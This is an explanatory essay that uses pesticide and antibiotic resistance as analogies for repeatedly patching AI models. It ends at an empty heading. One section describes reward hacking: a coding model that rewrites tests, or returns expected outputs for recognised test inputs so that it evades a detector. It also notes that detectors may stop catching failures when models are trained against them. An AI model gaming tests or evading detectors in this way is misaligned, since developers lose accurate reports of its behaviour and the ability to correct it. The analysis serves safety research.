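# Pesticide and antibiotic resistance as models for patching failures in AI systems

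## How a chemical fix selects for its own failure

Pesticide resistance is a heritable ability to survive a chemical dose that used to kill. Insects, weeds, fungi and rats have evolved it, and bacteria have evolved the equivalent against antibiotics. The earliest well-known case of pesticide resistance comes from fruit orchards in Washington State. When a chemical stops working, the grower or doctor usually switches to another, which may also stop working. Some AI safety researchers suspect that correcting the faults of trained AI models one after another follows the same pattern.

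San Jose scale is a small sap-sucking insect that growers in the early twentieth century sprayed with a mixture of lime and sulphur. In *Can insects become resistant to sprays?* (1914), the entomologist A. L. Melander reported that the mixture no longer worked everywhere. According to PCT's *First 'Superinsect' Reported 100 Years Ago* (2014), a trade-magazine account of that paper, the spray had been very effective in an earlier experiment at Wawawai, but 90% of the scales Melander sprayed at Clarkston survived. When he increased the active ingredient tenfold, 74% still survived.

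A failed spray alone is weak evidence of resistance. *Managing Pesticide Resistance* (Dennehy and Dunley, 1993), a guide for fruit growers, mentions failures that looked like resistance but were caused by soil microbes breaking down the chemical, overly alkaline spray water, or poor spraying. In *Varying susceptibility of the San José scale to sprays* (1915), a follow-up to his 1914 paper, Melander traced the differences to locality rather than to the strength of the solution. The cause was therefore probably the local insects rather than a weak mix, though a comparison between places cannot show that the survivors passed anything on to their young.

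Melander wrote of the scale becoming "acclimatized" to sulphur, which suggests that each insect had got used to it. Biologists now explain such cases by selection. Before anyone sprays, a few insects carry genes that happen to protect them. Some of these genes help the insect break the poison down faster, and others make the part of the body that the poison attacks less sensitive to it. The spray kills most of the unprotected insects and fewer of the protected ones. The survivors breed and pass on their genes, so protection becomes more common in the population even though no single insect has adapted.

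Resistance can spread quickly. Suppose one insect in a thousand is resistant, and each spray kills 99% of ordinary insects but only 10% of resistant ones. If we ignore mating, resistant insects make up about 8% of the survivors after the first spray and about 89% after the second. Biologists use the term selection pressure for how strongly a treatment favours some variants over others, and it is very high in this invented example.

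The protective genes are probably much older than the chemical industry. Georghiou (1986) pointed out in *The Magnitude of the Resistance Problem* that plants have been producing poisons for millions of years against the animals that eat them, and that these animals have evolved ways to detoxify the poisons or avoid their effects. He concluded that most pest species already carry genes that protect them against many modern pesticides. If he was right, some insects can survive even an entirely new chemical.

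### Two ways to end up spraying more

The pesticide treadmill is the cycle in which pesticide use breeds resistance and kills pests' natural enemies, so growers need more or newer pesticides. *Ecologically Based Pest Management* (1996), a U.S. National Research Council report, describes both the resistance and the loss of natural enemies. Either process can occur without the other.

Growers who see a spray weakening tend to raise the dose and then, if that fails, change products. Both steps continue to select for resistance. The new product may also be less effective from the start because of cross-resistance, in which resistance to one chemical also protects against another. Georghiou's example is a gene called *kdr*, which helps insects survive both DDT and pyrethroids, a later class of insecticide. Insects with two copies of the gene often showed more than a thousandfold resistance to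 pyrethroids. He feared that pyrethroids would lose their effectiveness sooner in countries that had switched to them directly from DDT. Replacements can also cost much more. The National Research Council cites malaria programmes whose costs rose more than fivefold when malathion replaced DDT, and 15- to 20-fold when propoxur, fenitrothion or deltamethrin replaced malathion.

The loss of natural enemies can put growers on the pesticide treadmill even if no pest evolves resistance. Many plant-eating insects stay scarce because other creatures eat them, and a broad-spectrum insecticide kills those predators too. The pest may then return in larger numbers than before, which entomologists call resurgence, or a previously minor insect may become a serious pest.

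Researchers have produced the effect on purpose. The National Research Council, drawing on the entomologists Paul DeBach and David Rosen, describes citrus experiments in which DDT increased populations of California red scale 36-fold to more than 1,200-fold over several years. Two and a half months after a single application, an index of citrus red mite numbers stood at 2,303 on treated trees and 377 on untreated ones. The comparison is convincing because a good season for mites would have raised their numbers on both groups of trees.

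A standard pair of equations for predators and prey gives one reason. Let *H* be the number of pests and *P* the number of predators. Pests multiply at a rate *r* and predators die at a rate *m*, while *a* and *b* measure how much each meeting between the two costs the pests and benefits the predators:

d*H*/d*t* = *rH* − *aHP*

d*P*/d*t* = *bHP* − *mP*

Both populations hold steady when *H* = *m*/*b* and *P* = *r*/*a*. If a spray kills both species at the same rate *q*, the steady values become *H* = (*m* + *q*)/*b* and *P* = (*r* − *q*)/*a*, so there are more pests and fewer predators than before. A spray that doubles the predators' death rate also doubles the steady number of pests. The model is crude because nothing except predators limits its pests, and a spray with *q* greater than *r* would wipe them out. In real fields, pests can also increase because some insects and mites lay more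 eggs after a dose too small to kill them.

The two processes also reinforce each other. Predators eat resistant and susceptible insects alike, as Dennehy and Dunley note, so losing them removes a source of pest deaths that doesn't favour resistance. Cotton growers in the American South faced both problems at once. They adopted DDT and related compounds against the boll weevil in 1950, and by 1954 entomologists were reporting weevils that resisted DDT. Growers switched to other insecticides, chiefly organophosphates such as methyl parathion, and these killed the natural enemies of the bollworm and the tobacco budworm, until then minor pests. Growers returned to DDT to control the bollworm, which resisted it by 1962, and then to methyl parathion, which also failed. By 1968, according to the National Research Council, it was not unusual for a grower to spray 15 to 18 times a season and still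 lack satisfactory control.

The cycle can end. The fungicide benomyl controlled a rot of cyclamen plants until resistant strains of the rot fungus appeared. The disease was then worse than it had been before benomyl, because the fungicide had also eliminated a rival mould that had held the fungus back. Eventually the mould evolved resistance too, and the old balance returned.

### Antibiotics and Fleming's warning

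Antibiotics select for resistance as pesticides do. The drug kills susceptible bacteria, resistant ones multiply, and doctors change drugs. Pesticides also kill pests' natural enemies, which has only a loose parallel in medicine. An antibiotic that kills ordinary gut bacteria can let *Clostridioides difficile*, a cause of severe diarrhoea, take over.

Bacteria can also become resistant without inheriting resistance from a parent cell. Many carry resistance genes on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that one cell can copy into another, sometimes into a cell of a different species. A gene that became common in a harmless species because of a drug can therefore spread to a dangerous one. The National Research Council reports that plasmids have helped spread resistance to both antibiotics and copper among bacteria that attack crops.

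Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his Nobel lecture of December 1945, when the drug was still new. He said it was not difficult to make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses too small to kill them, and he worried about a time when anyone could buy penicillin in a shop. In his example, an imaginary Mr X takes too little for a sore throat, breeds resistant streptococci and infects his wife, who dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works against them. Fleming concluded that people who use penicillin should take enough to kill the microbes.

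Advice to farmers has often contradicted Fleming's rule of giving a full dose. C. J. Briejèr, a director of the Dutch Plant Protection Service, wanted growers to spray as little as they could and accept some damage. Dennehy and Dunley think that heavy dosing rarely works in orchards, because spray lands unevenly even at high rates. Some insects always get a partial dose, which the resistant ones are more likely to survive. Fleming's rule assumes that the full dose reaches the whole population, which is easier to achieve in a patient than in an orchard.

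### Who named the treadmill

People usually credit the phrase "pesticide treadmill" to Robert van den Bosch, a University of California entomologist who published *The Pesticide Conspiracy* in 1978. But by 1962 Marshall Laird had compared chemical control to a treadmill in describing Nissan Island, in the South Pacific. Spraying there was intensive during the Second World War and stopped when the war ended. Malaria-carrying mosquitoes then swarmed back before their predators could recover. Laird argued that people who begin spraying become afraid to stop. The treadmill he described resulted from killing predators and did not involve resistance.

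Other writers cite DeBach's 1951 article, which a bibliography at UC Riverside lists as "The necessity for an ecological approach to pest control on citrus in California". The article is a natural citation for the idea, and by 1959 other California entomologists were citing it in support of combining biological with chemical control. But it is a poor citation for the word "treadmill", since neither the title nor that early use connects the word with DeBach. Van den Bosch probably deserves credit for popularizing the phrase and may have coined it, but he did not invent the comparison.

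### How developers train and patch a language model

A language model is a program that computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. It does this using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction with what actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that continuation more probable. After this, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds that nobody wants from an assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers.

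Reinforcement learning trains the model with scores instead of the examples used in earlier stages. The model produces several answers to a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The grader may be a person, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Because training depends only on the score, it also makes answers more probable when they score well without doing what the designers wanted. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking.

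Developers find failures by attacking their own models before release, running standard tests, reading transcripts and collecting complaints from users. They also build detectors, which are tests, classifiers or monitors that flag unwanted behaviour. A patch is any change they make to the model's training, instructions or filters in response to a failure they have seen. It may be new training examples, a stricter grader, a line added to the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, or a filter that blocks certain requests or answers.

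Suppose a coding model sometimes passes tests by rewriting them. Its developers build a detector for altered test files and, during further reinforcement learning, lower the reward whenever it fires. Genuine fixes to the code avoid the penalty, but so does code that leaves the test files alone, recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Which of the two becomes more common depends on how often the model already produces each one and how well each one scores, much as a pesticide's effect depends on which insects are already in the orchard.

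The resemblance has some obvious limits. Spraying selects among separate insects, whereas training adjusts one set of parameters directly, so Melander's word "acclimatized" would describe a model better than it described the scale insects. A filter outside the model puts no selection pressure on the parameters unless its verdicts feed back into training, although people trying to get past the filter can adapt to it. Developers can also go back to an old copy of a model, which growers can't do with an insect population.

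### When a series of fixes is a treadmill

In a treadmill, the fix itself makes later failures more likely, harder to detect or harder to correct. A long list of fixes is not enough to show that this is happening, because a developer who issues fifty patches in a year may have had fifty unrelated faults and permanently removed one with each patch.

Researchers can measure all of them by keeping an unpatched copy of the model for comparison, which serves the same purpose as the untreated trees in the DDT experiments. Later failures have become more likely if the patched model fails more often than the unpatched copy on a held-out test, meaning a test for the failure that nobody used to train or choose the patch. Without a held-out test, a patch can look successful only because the model has improved on the cases its developers showed it. Correction has become harder if the next patch needs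 more data, computing or staff time to achieve the same reduction in failures, or if it takes away more of what the model does well.

It is a bad sign when a detector catches a smaller share of the failures that remain after a patch, but the model may still fail less often than before. A patch might remove nine failures in ten and leave only the one that the detector misses, so that developers have a better model but are unable to detect its remaining failures. A single success rate doesn't show both how often the model fails and what share of those failures the detector catches. Orchards offer little guidance here, since a grower can inspect the bark for surviving scale insects. With AI models, detection may be a more serious problem than either of the others, because developers can train a model against a detector and then rely on the same detector to tell them whether the patch worked.

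## Mathematical models of how fast resistance spreads

A simple model shows when a treatment makes resistance more common and how quickly. Suppose a chemical reaches a share *u* of a population and kills a share *e* of the susceptible organisms it reaches. A share *eu* of all the susceptible organisms then dies and 1 − *eu* survives. Resistant organisms all survive the chemical, but they may pay a fitness cost, which is the disadvantage they suffer when the chemical is absent. The model assumes that this cost reduces their offspring by a share *c*, whether or not the chemical reaches them. The odds of resistance are the number of resistant organisms divided by the number of susceptible ones, and they change each generation as follows:

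new odds = old odds × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *eu*)

The odds rise whenever *c* is smaller than *eu*. Even costly resistance can therefore spread if the treatment kills enough of the susceptible population.

With a 90% kill (*e* = 0.9), full coverage (*u* = 1) and no cost, the odds multiply by ten each generation. Resistance then goes from one organism in a million to half the population in six generations. A grower would notice nothing for most of that time, since resistant insects make up only about 1% of the population after four generations, and then 9% after five.

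Leaving a fifth of the population untreated (*u* = 0.8) lowers the multiplier to about 3.6, and resistance takes about 11 generations to reach a frequency of one half. A fitness cost of 10% adds only one more generation. Fitness costs matter much more when little of the population is treated. If the chemical reaches only a tenth of the population, resistance without a fitness cost takes about 147 generations to reach one half, and resistance with a 10% cost declines from the start.

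The starting frequency has only a modest effect on how long resistance takes, because the odds multiply each generation. In the first example, making resistance a hundred times rarer at the start delays it by only two generations. But a long series of chemicals can raise the starting frequency by much more than a hundredfold. Georghiou and Taylor (1986), in *Factors Influencing the Evolution of Resistance*, report that Colorado potato beetles on Long Island took seven years to become resistant to DDT, five to azinphosmethyl, two to carbofuran, two to pyrethroids and one to pyrethroids with an added booster chemical. If DDT resistance started at one beetle in a million and nothing else changed, the model gives two years for carbofuran only if about 2% of the beetles were already resistant to it. Cross-resistance from the earlier sprays could explain this, though heavier spraying would also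 have shortened the time.

The model's unit of time is the generation, so slow breeders should take more years to become resistant. Georghiou and Taylor compared a few soil pests exposed to the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin. Root maggots, which have three or four generations a year, became resistant after five years, while a sugarcane wireworm with a two-year life cycle took 20. Some bacteria can go through six generations in a day.

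The formula also gives the recovery time once treatment stops, when the odds are multiplied by 1 − *c* each generation. If resistance lowers fitness by 10% (*c* = 0.1), full treatment raises its frequency from one in a million to half in about six generations, and falling back to one in a million takes about 131. Growers could in theory rotate through enough unrelated chemicals for each one to recover before its next turn, but here they would need about 22. *Population Biology of Pesticide Resistance*, a chapter in the same 1986 volume as Georghiou and Taylor's, describes this kind of rotation and rejects it as a long-term solution for much the same reason. Resistance may also never decline, because resistant pests can acquire other genes that reduce the loss of fitness.

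All of this assumes that some organisms are resistant to begin with. Corn borers never showed resistance to DDT despite many years of intensive treatment in the American corn belt, and Georghiou and Taylor think they lacked the necessary genes. In a small population, a mutation for resistance may not exist yet, or its first carrier may die by accident. Most models of pesticide resistance ignore this by assuming an infinitely large population, which makes them too pessimistic about new chemicals.

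### Two gene copies and the refuge

The formula suits bacteria, which usually carry one copy of each gene. Insects carry two, one from each parent, and growers can exploit this. Let R be the version of a gene that protects against a poison and S the ordinary version, so that an insect is RR, RS or SS. While R is rare, almost every copy is in an RS insect. If one gene copy in a thousand is R and mating is random, about two insects in a thousand are RS and only one in a million is RR. The early spread of resistance therefore depends almost entirely on whether RS insects survive the poison. Resistance is called dominant if RS insects survive as well as RR insects, and recessive if they die as readily as SS insects.

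The same gene can be dominant at one dose and recessive at another. Georghiou and Taylor give the example of *Culex quinquefasciatus* mosquitoes, whose RS larvae survive a small dose of the pyrethroid permethrin but die at a larger one. The high-dose/refuge strategy relies on this effect. Growers apply a dose strong enough to kill RS insects, but they leave an untreated refuge where susceptible insects survive and breed. The few RR survivors then mate mostly with SS insects from the refuge, producing RS offspring that the next treatment kills.

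Suppose a treatment kills every RS and SS insect on 95% of the land, the other 5% is refuge, and all the survivors mate at random. If R starts at one gene copy in a thousand, it becomes 1.9% more common in the next generation and takes more than fifty generations to reach half of all copies. If RS insects survived the treatment, R would become about 19 times as common in one generation and would pass half of all copies in three generations.

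Susceptible immigrants can even make R rarer. If they supply a tenth of the breeding insects in each generation of this example, R declines if it starts below about 0.6% of gene copies and spreads if it starts above that. Georghiou and Taylor put typical starting frequencies between 0.01% and 1%, so either outcome is possible. The same programme could therefore hold resistance down in one place and fail in another, and nobody would know the starting frequency in advance.

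The strategy is also sensitive to small failures in the dose. If 1% of RS insects on the treated land survive, R grows by about 21% a generation instead of 1.9%. An entomologist who tested 100 RS insects would have a more than one-in-three chance of seeing no survivors and wrongly concluding that the dose was high enough. A dose that starts high enough also falls below the required level as residues decay, and other genes can make RS insects hardier.

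Survivors may also fail to meet susceptible mates. If insects mate close to where they grew up, RR insects mate with one another and produce RR offspring. Georghiou and Taylor mention Californian poultry houses whose owners had put up screens to keep flies out. The flies breeding inside had the highest resistance in the state, probably in part because the screens also kept out susceptible flies. High doses therefore work poorly without a refuge, because they kill nearly all the susceptible insects that RR survivors would otherwise have mated with.

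### Why combinations should last longer

A combination is two or more treatments with different modes of action, used at once on the same population. If one bacterium in 10⁸ has a mutation that protects it from drug A and one in 10⁷ has a mutation that protects it from drug B, an infection of a billion bacteria contains about 10 cells that resist A and about 100 that resist B. If the mutations are independent, one cell in 10¹⁵ has both, so the two drugs together would leave a survivor in roughly one such infection in a million.

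When a doctor gives drug A alone, the ten cells that resist it survive. If these grow back to a billion, about 100 of them will also resist drug B. Giving B next kills all the others, leaving the patient with an infection that resists both drugs.

The combination's advantage disappears if the infection already resists drug A, because A then adds only side effects. It also disappears if a single mutation or plasmid makes the bacteria resistant to both drugs. If A lasts longer in the body than B, the bacteria are exposed to A alone for part of each day.

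The review *Heterogeneity of selection and the evolution of resistance* (REX Consortium, 2013) collected 29 modelling papers that compared at least two ways of using several pesticides or drugs. Besides combination, the papers covered rotation (using different treatments one after another on a schedule), mixing (giving different treatments to different patients or fields at the same time) and sequential use (relying on one treatment until it fails).

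| Strategies compared | Model comparisons | First lasts longer | Equal | Second lasts longer | Depends on settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination and sequential use | 14 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Combination and rotation | 16 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Combination and mixing | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation and sequential use | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation and mixing | 11 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Mixing and sequential use | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

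Combination won 30 of its 37 comparisons, and sequential use, which growers and doctors tend to use by default, never won any. These results somewhat overstate combination's advantage, because most of the models gave both chemicals at full dose, so the combination contained twice as much chemical as the other strategies. Few models included half doses. The models' results are also not independent, since many share the assumption that resistance to each chemical is rare at the start. Combination did not clearly beat rotation in the much smaller number of experiments that the REX Consortium found, though many of these started with resistance already common or ended before it could appear.

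Fitness costs can reverse the ranking, making combination worse than rotation and mixing. Rotation and mixing both create times or places without drug A, where resistance to A carries a fitness cost and no benefit. A combination applied to the whole population leaves no such times or places. The two studies in which combination did worse than both alternatives had high fitness costs and no untreated refuge. A refuge restores places where resistance is a disadvantage, and some refuge usually exists by accident, such as people outside hospital or weed seeds dormant in the soil.

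### The dispute over rotation and mixing in hospitals

Hospitals often have to treat an infection before they know which bacterium is responsible, so they need a rule for choosing the default drug. One such rule, called cycling, rotates the default so that bacteria that adapt to one drug soon face another. *Ecological theory suggests that antimicrobial cycling will not reduce antimicrobial resistance* (Bergstrom, Lo and Lipsitch, 2004) modelled a hospital and found that cycling was unlikely to slow resistance and might make it worse. Mixing, in which different patients receive different drugs during the same period, did better in the model.

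Their explanation is that hospitals change drugs slowly compared with how quickly bacteria spread between patients. Suppose a ward uses drug A for three months and then drug B for three months. During the first period, a strain that resists A can pass from patient to patient and encounter only A. If the ward instead mixes the drugs, giving each to half the patients, about half of the strain's new hosts are taking B, which kills it. Mixing therefore exposes the bacteria to more variety than cycling does, although a doctor looking at the whole year might think the opposite. In the University of Washington's *Cycling antibiotics ineffective, study shows* (2004), Bergstrom acknowledged that if the cycling trials then under way succeeded, researchers would have to look for a new explanation of why.

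The argument from variety may also explain why two models of insecticide resistance in the REX Consortium's review favoured rotation over mixing. A grower can change insecticides between insect generations, whereas a three-month hospital cycle may span thousands of bacterial generations. The REX Consortium suggests alternating drugs within each patient might do better than either hospital-wide plan.

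Malaria models also support mixing. Boni, Smith and Laxminarayan (2008) compared giving a whole population one first-line drug, cycling through drugs, and mixing, in which different patients get different first-line drugs at the same time. Mixing gave the best clinical results. They suggest that cycling lowers the parasites' average fitness faster than mixing does, which makes it easier for a new resistant type to outcompete them.

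Cycling also has defenders. Uecker and Bonhoeffer (2021), in *Antibiotic treatment protocols revisited*, list the modelling studies and describe an exchange that began in 2010. Beardmore and Peña-Miller argued for "reactive" cycling, in which the hospital always defaults to the drug with less resistance at that moment. Bonhoeffer and colleagues replied that mixing was better, and a further paper by Beardmore and Peña-Miller found neither ordinary cycling nor mixing clearly better. Reactive cycling requires the hospital to monitor resistance continually, so its success in a model is weak evidence for cycling on a fixed schedule.

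Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In the field's early model, published in 1997, Bonhoeffer, Lipsitch and Levin found that combination did best when they counted uninfected patients over a fixed period. Mixing did better when they counted them only until half the infections resisted both drugs, though they did not explore this criterion systematically. Uecker and Bonhoeffer found a sharper reversal in their own model. Combination ranked first and cycling last by the number of uninfected patients in the first year, but the order reversed when they measured how long a doubly resistant strain took to infect 10% of patients.

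Combining two antibiotics can clear infections well and still help a doubly resistant strain spread quickly once it exists, because the combination kills the singly resistant strains that would have competed for the same patients. In one of Uecker and Bonhoeffer's examples, a doubly resistant strain arose more often under cycling than under combination but spread more slowly, because singly resistant strains competed with it.

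Uecker and Bonhoeffer prefer to judge a plan mainly by how many patients recover, since a hospital could avoid resistance perfectly by treating nobody. Jamieson-Lane, Friedrich and Blasius (2022), in *Comparing optimization criteria in antibiotic allocation protocols*, go further and show that criteria aimed mainly at slowing resistance work against patients' health in both the short and the long term. Putting patients' health first seems right for choosing between hospital plans, but resistance still needs to be measured separately, because a plan that cures more people this year may leave doctors without a drug they will need later. Trials have not settled the dispute between cycling and mixing. *Antibiotic Cycling and Antibiotic Mixing* reports that the clinical data cover nearly 4 million patient-days but are too variable to call either approach successful.

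### Does a high dose prevent resistance?

The old medical case for high doses, which goes back to Paul Ehrlich before Fleming, is that killing bacteria quickly leaves fewer of them to divide and so fewer chances for a resistant mutant to appear. This argument has little to do with RS insects. Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, accept it but describe an opposing effect. Before treatment, ordinary bacteria use up resources and provoke an immune response, and both keep resistant bacteria scarce. A high dose removes the ordinary bacteria faster and lets any resistant ones multiply, an effect known as competitive release.

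In this model, the probability that resistance emerges in a patient is approximately 1 − exp(−*H*), where the hazard *H* has two parts. The first is the rate at which mutants appear during treatment multiplied by each one's chance of escaping early extinction, summed over the whole course. The second covers resistant bacteria already present when treatment began. Raising the dose usually lowers the rate of new mutants but raises the chance that each resistant cell escapes extinction.

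Either effect can be larger, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a low dose allows 100 mutants to appear, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping. The hazard is 0.1 and the risk of resistance is about 10%. A high dose allows only ten mutants, but each has a one-in-20 chance of escaping because its competitors are gone, so the hazard is 0.5 and the risk is about 39%. If the high dose allowed only one mutant, the risk would be about 5% and the high dose would be the better choice.

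Day and Read found the same sensitivity in simulations of an infection that the immune system can eventually clear. They varied only how much drug the resistant strain could tolerate, running each version of the model 5,000 times at each dose. High doses worked best when the largest safe dose still suppressed that strain. When the largest safe dose could not suppress it, the smallest effective dose worked best, because high doses led to few but very large outbreaks of resistant bacteria, while low doses led to more outbreaks, most of them too small to matter clinically.

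In all their models the hazard was highest at some middle dose. Resistant bacteria stay in check when an infection is untreated, and an enormous dose would kill even them. The best dose is therefore either the lowest effective one or the highest safe one. They observe that doctors who cautiously avoid both may be using the doses that favour resistance most.

Ankomah and Levin had defended high doses in 2014 with their own model. Day and Read replied that the two models measure different outcomes. Ankomah and Levin counted resistance as having emerged when a single resistant cell appeared, which high doses make less likely in both models. Day and Read counted it only once resistant bacteria were numerous enough to cause symptoms or infect someone else. Their measure is better for a patient, because one resistant cell does no harm. But Day and Read limited their general argument to strains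 that no safe dose can suppress much, which excludes the cases where high doses work best. One such case is modern HIV treatment, which uses drug combinations that can stop the virus from replicating if patients take them reliably.

The choice of treatment therefore depends on whether resistant microbes are already present and whether a safe dose can stop them. The REX Consortium recommends aggressive treatment mainly with new chemicals to which nobody has yet found resistance, and warns that it can backfire once resistant strains are established. In *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, Hansen, Woods and Read (2017) analysed treatment that contains an infection or tumour instead of trying to eliminate it. In some cases containment more than doubled the time before treatment failed, even when resistance did not reduce fitness. The surviving susceptible cells hold back resistant ones by competing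 with them, somewhat as refuge insects hold back resistance by mating with resistant survivors.

### Why vaccines seldom meet resistance

Most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples from British hospitals were resistant to penicillin six years after its introduction, yet most human vaccines still work after decades. Both strongly favour any microbe that can survive them. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) attribute the difference to when vaccines act and how many targets they attack.

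Patients usually take a drug after falling ill, when the microbes are already numerous and varied and may be spreading to other people. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks the microbes while they are still few. In animal experiments that Kennedy and Read cite, vaccination lowered the peak number of tuberculosis bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000 and the amount of measles virus by a factor of at least 1,000. If a vaccine held the billion bacteria of the earlier example to a million, the expected number of cells resistant to drug A would fall from 10 to 0.01. Early clearance also leaves a partly resistant microbe little time to infect anyone else.

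Drugs often block one step in one chemical pathway, whereas a vaccine usually prompts the body to make many kinds of antibody, which bind to different parts of the microbe. After a tetanus booster, healthy people can have about 100 distinct antibodies against the toxin. This works like a drug combination with far more ingredients than a doctor could prescribe. Antibodies also differ from person to person, so a microbe that escapes one person's immune response may not escape the next person's. This is similar to mixing, in which different patients get different drugs.

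The exceptions fit the explanation well. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, kept the birds healthy but let the virus multiply and spread, and it evolved to overcome two generations of vaccines. Protection against hepatitis B depends almost entirely on one site of nine amino acids, and any of several single mutations can let the virus escape. In farmed trout and salmon, the bacterium *Yersinia ruckeri* escaped a vaccine through a single mutation that made it lose its flagella, the threads it swims with. Newer whooping cough vaccines contain few bacterial proteins and may not prevent infection, and strains that lack one of those proteins, pertactin, have become more common in several countries.

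Kennedy and Read already knew of these failures when they proposed the explanation, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They also acknowledge that researchers may have developed vaccines mainly against microbes that change little. They exclude cases in which other strains replace the ones a vaccine targets, since the vaccine still works against its targets. That is reasonable for a study of resistance, but the replacement strains can still make patients ill. Researchers can at least test the explanation on new products. Kennedy and Read's *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials* (2020) proposed using samples that vaccine trials were already collecting to estimate how easily the virus might escape each vaccine.

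Drugs given early can work in the same way. Treating HIV with zidovudine alone routinely leads to resistance, but when health workers took it soon after exposure to the virus, their risk of infection fell fivefold. Early use doesn't help once resistant strains are circulating, because the drug then protects people only from the susceptible strains that compete with the resistant ones.

### Susceptibility as a shared resource

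The models so far describe how to slow resistance, but a grower may have good reasons not to do so. In 1974 the economists Darrell Hueth and Uri Regev treated pests' susceptibility as a stock that each spray depletes, as mining depletes an ore deposit. The grower's cost of spraying then includes the chemical, the labour and the loss of some future pest control.

If pests move between farms, most of that loss falls on other people. Suppose an extra spray earns one farmer $50 but makes resistance more common, which costs each of the 100 farmers in a valley $1 in later control. The farmer who sprays nets $49, but the valley as a whole loses $50. Every farmer faces the same choice, so all of them spray and all end up worse off. A refuge has the reverse problem, because its owner bears the crop damage while the whole valley benefits from the susceptible insects. The REX Consortium calls this a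 tragedy of the commons and notes that drug companies, doctors, patients and public authorities also have conflicting interests in preserving a drug.

Susceptibility, unlike ore, can sometimes grow back. Laxminarayan and Simpson (2000), in *Biological Limits on Agricultural Intensification*, compare it to a fishery and ask how much refuge would be best for society as a whole. They find that preserving as much susceptibility as biology allows is usually not worthwhile, because land left as refuge produces less now. Some purely biological studies had recommended preserving the maximum.

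The best amount also depends on the discount rate, which is how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait for it. A crop loss of $100 ten years from now counts as about $61 today at a discount rate of 5% and about $25 at 15%. The higher the rate, the less susceptibility is worth keeping. It may therefore be rational for a farmer in debt to use up a chemical, even with no neighbours to share the loss. If the fitness cost in the spread formula is zero and no susceptible insects arrive from elsewhere, susceptibility never grows back, so the ore is a better comparison than the fishery.

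## Laboratory experiments that evolve resistance

Most of the models above start with a few resistant organisms and give resistance a fixed fitness cost. Unlike Melander in his orchards, experimenters can start with a single susceptible strain and run several copies of an experiment side by side. Any resistance that appears must then have arisen during the experiment, and comparing the copies shows whether evolution takes the same course each time.

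### Watching bacteria become resistant

A fixed dose of an antibiotic stops selecting for more resistance once the bacteria have adapted to it. Toprak, Veres and colleagues (2012), in *Evolutionary paths to antibiotic resistance under dynamically sustained drug selection*, avoided this with a device they call the morbidostat, which raises the dose as resistance grows. Every 11 minutes it dilutes the culture with growth medium, which contains the drug only if the culture is dense enough and is growing faster than the dilution thins it. The dose therefore settles at whatever level halves the bacteria's growth rate.

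In one experiment, researchers started 15 populations from a single susceptible strain of *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, and exposed each to one of three antibiotics, with five populations per drug. Over about 20 days, the dose needed to halve growth rose roughly 1,680-fold for trimethoprim, 870-fold for chloramphenicol and 10-fold for doxycycline.

Trimethoprim blocks a single enzyme, and most of the mutations in the bacteria exposed to it were in that enzyme's gene. Their resistance rose in steps, with pauses until the next rare mutation appeared. Two of the five populations acquired the same four mutations in the same order. Across all five, the order was so similar that random ordering would produce as much similarity only 0.2% of the time. Resistance to the other two drugs, chloramphenicol and doxycycline, rose smoothly because many different mutations could increase it. Every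 population that evolved resistance to one of these two drugs also resisted the other, despite never having been exposed to it.

Some drugs are much harder for bacteria to resist than others. In *Quantifying the Determinants of Evolutionary Dynamics*, Chevereau, Dravecká and colleagues (2015) exposed bacteria to nitrofurantoin in a morbidostat. Resistance evolved extremely slowly, even though the drug damages DNA and so speeds up mutation. Single mutations usually gave much less protection against nitrofurantoin than against other drugs. The simple spread formula doesn't account for this difference, because it assumes that every resistant organism survives.

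Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, made the evolution of resistance visible on a 120 by 60 cm plate of agar jelly. The outer bands contained no drug, and the dose rose tenfold with each band towards the centre. For trimethoprim, the first dose was three times what stops ordinary *E. coli*, and the last was 3,000 times. The bacteria swam inwards until the drug stopped them. Then a mutant crossed into the next band, its descendants spread out, and the process repeated.

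The bacteria reached the highest dose of trimethoprim in 10 days and the highest dose of another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, in 12. Samples from the centre were about 10,000 times as resistant to trimethoprim as the original strain, and 100,000 times as resistant to ciprofloxacin. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* (2024) describes a similar plate with ampicillin, on which bacteria crossed the last band within nine days and became more than 400 times as resistant. Bacteria on a second plate developed similar levels of resistance.

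Baym and colleagues also tried removing the intermediate doses. Bacteria that went straight from no drug to the highest dose never adapted to it. With one intermediate band they usually adapted, though more slowly if that band was too strong. A moderate dose lets partly resistant bacteria multiply until one acquires the next mutation. This supports Fleming's advice to give a full dose, but it doesn't address Day and Read's objection about resistant bacteria that are already present.

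Some of the most resistant bacteria on the plate arose behind the advancing front and stayed trapped there, because their relatives had already used up the nutrients. When Baym and colleagues moved three of these mutants ahead of the front, all three grew at a dose that stopped the bacteria at the front. In a well-stirred flask, such mutants would have had a better chance of taking over.

### Why stopping the drug may not restore susceptibility

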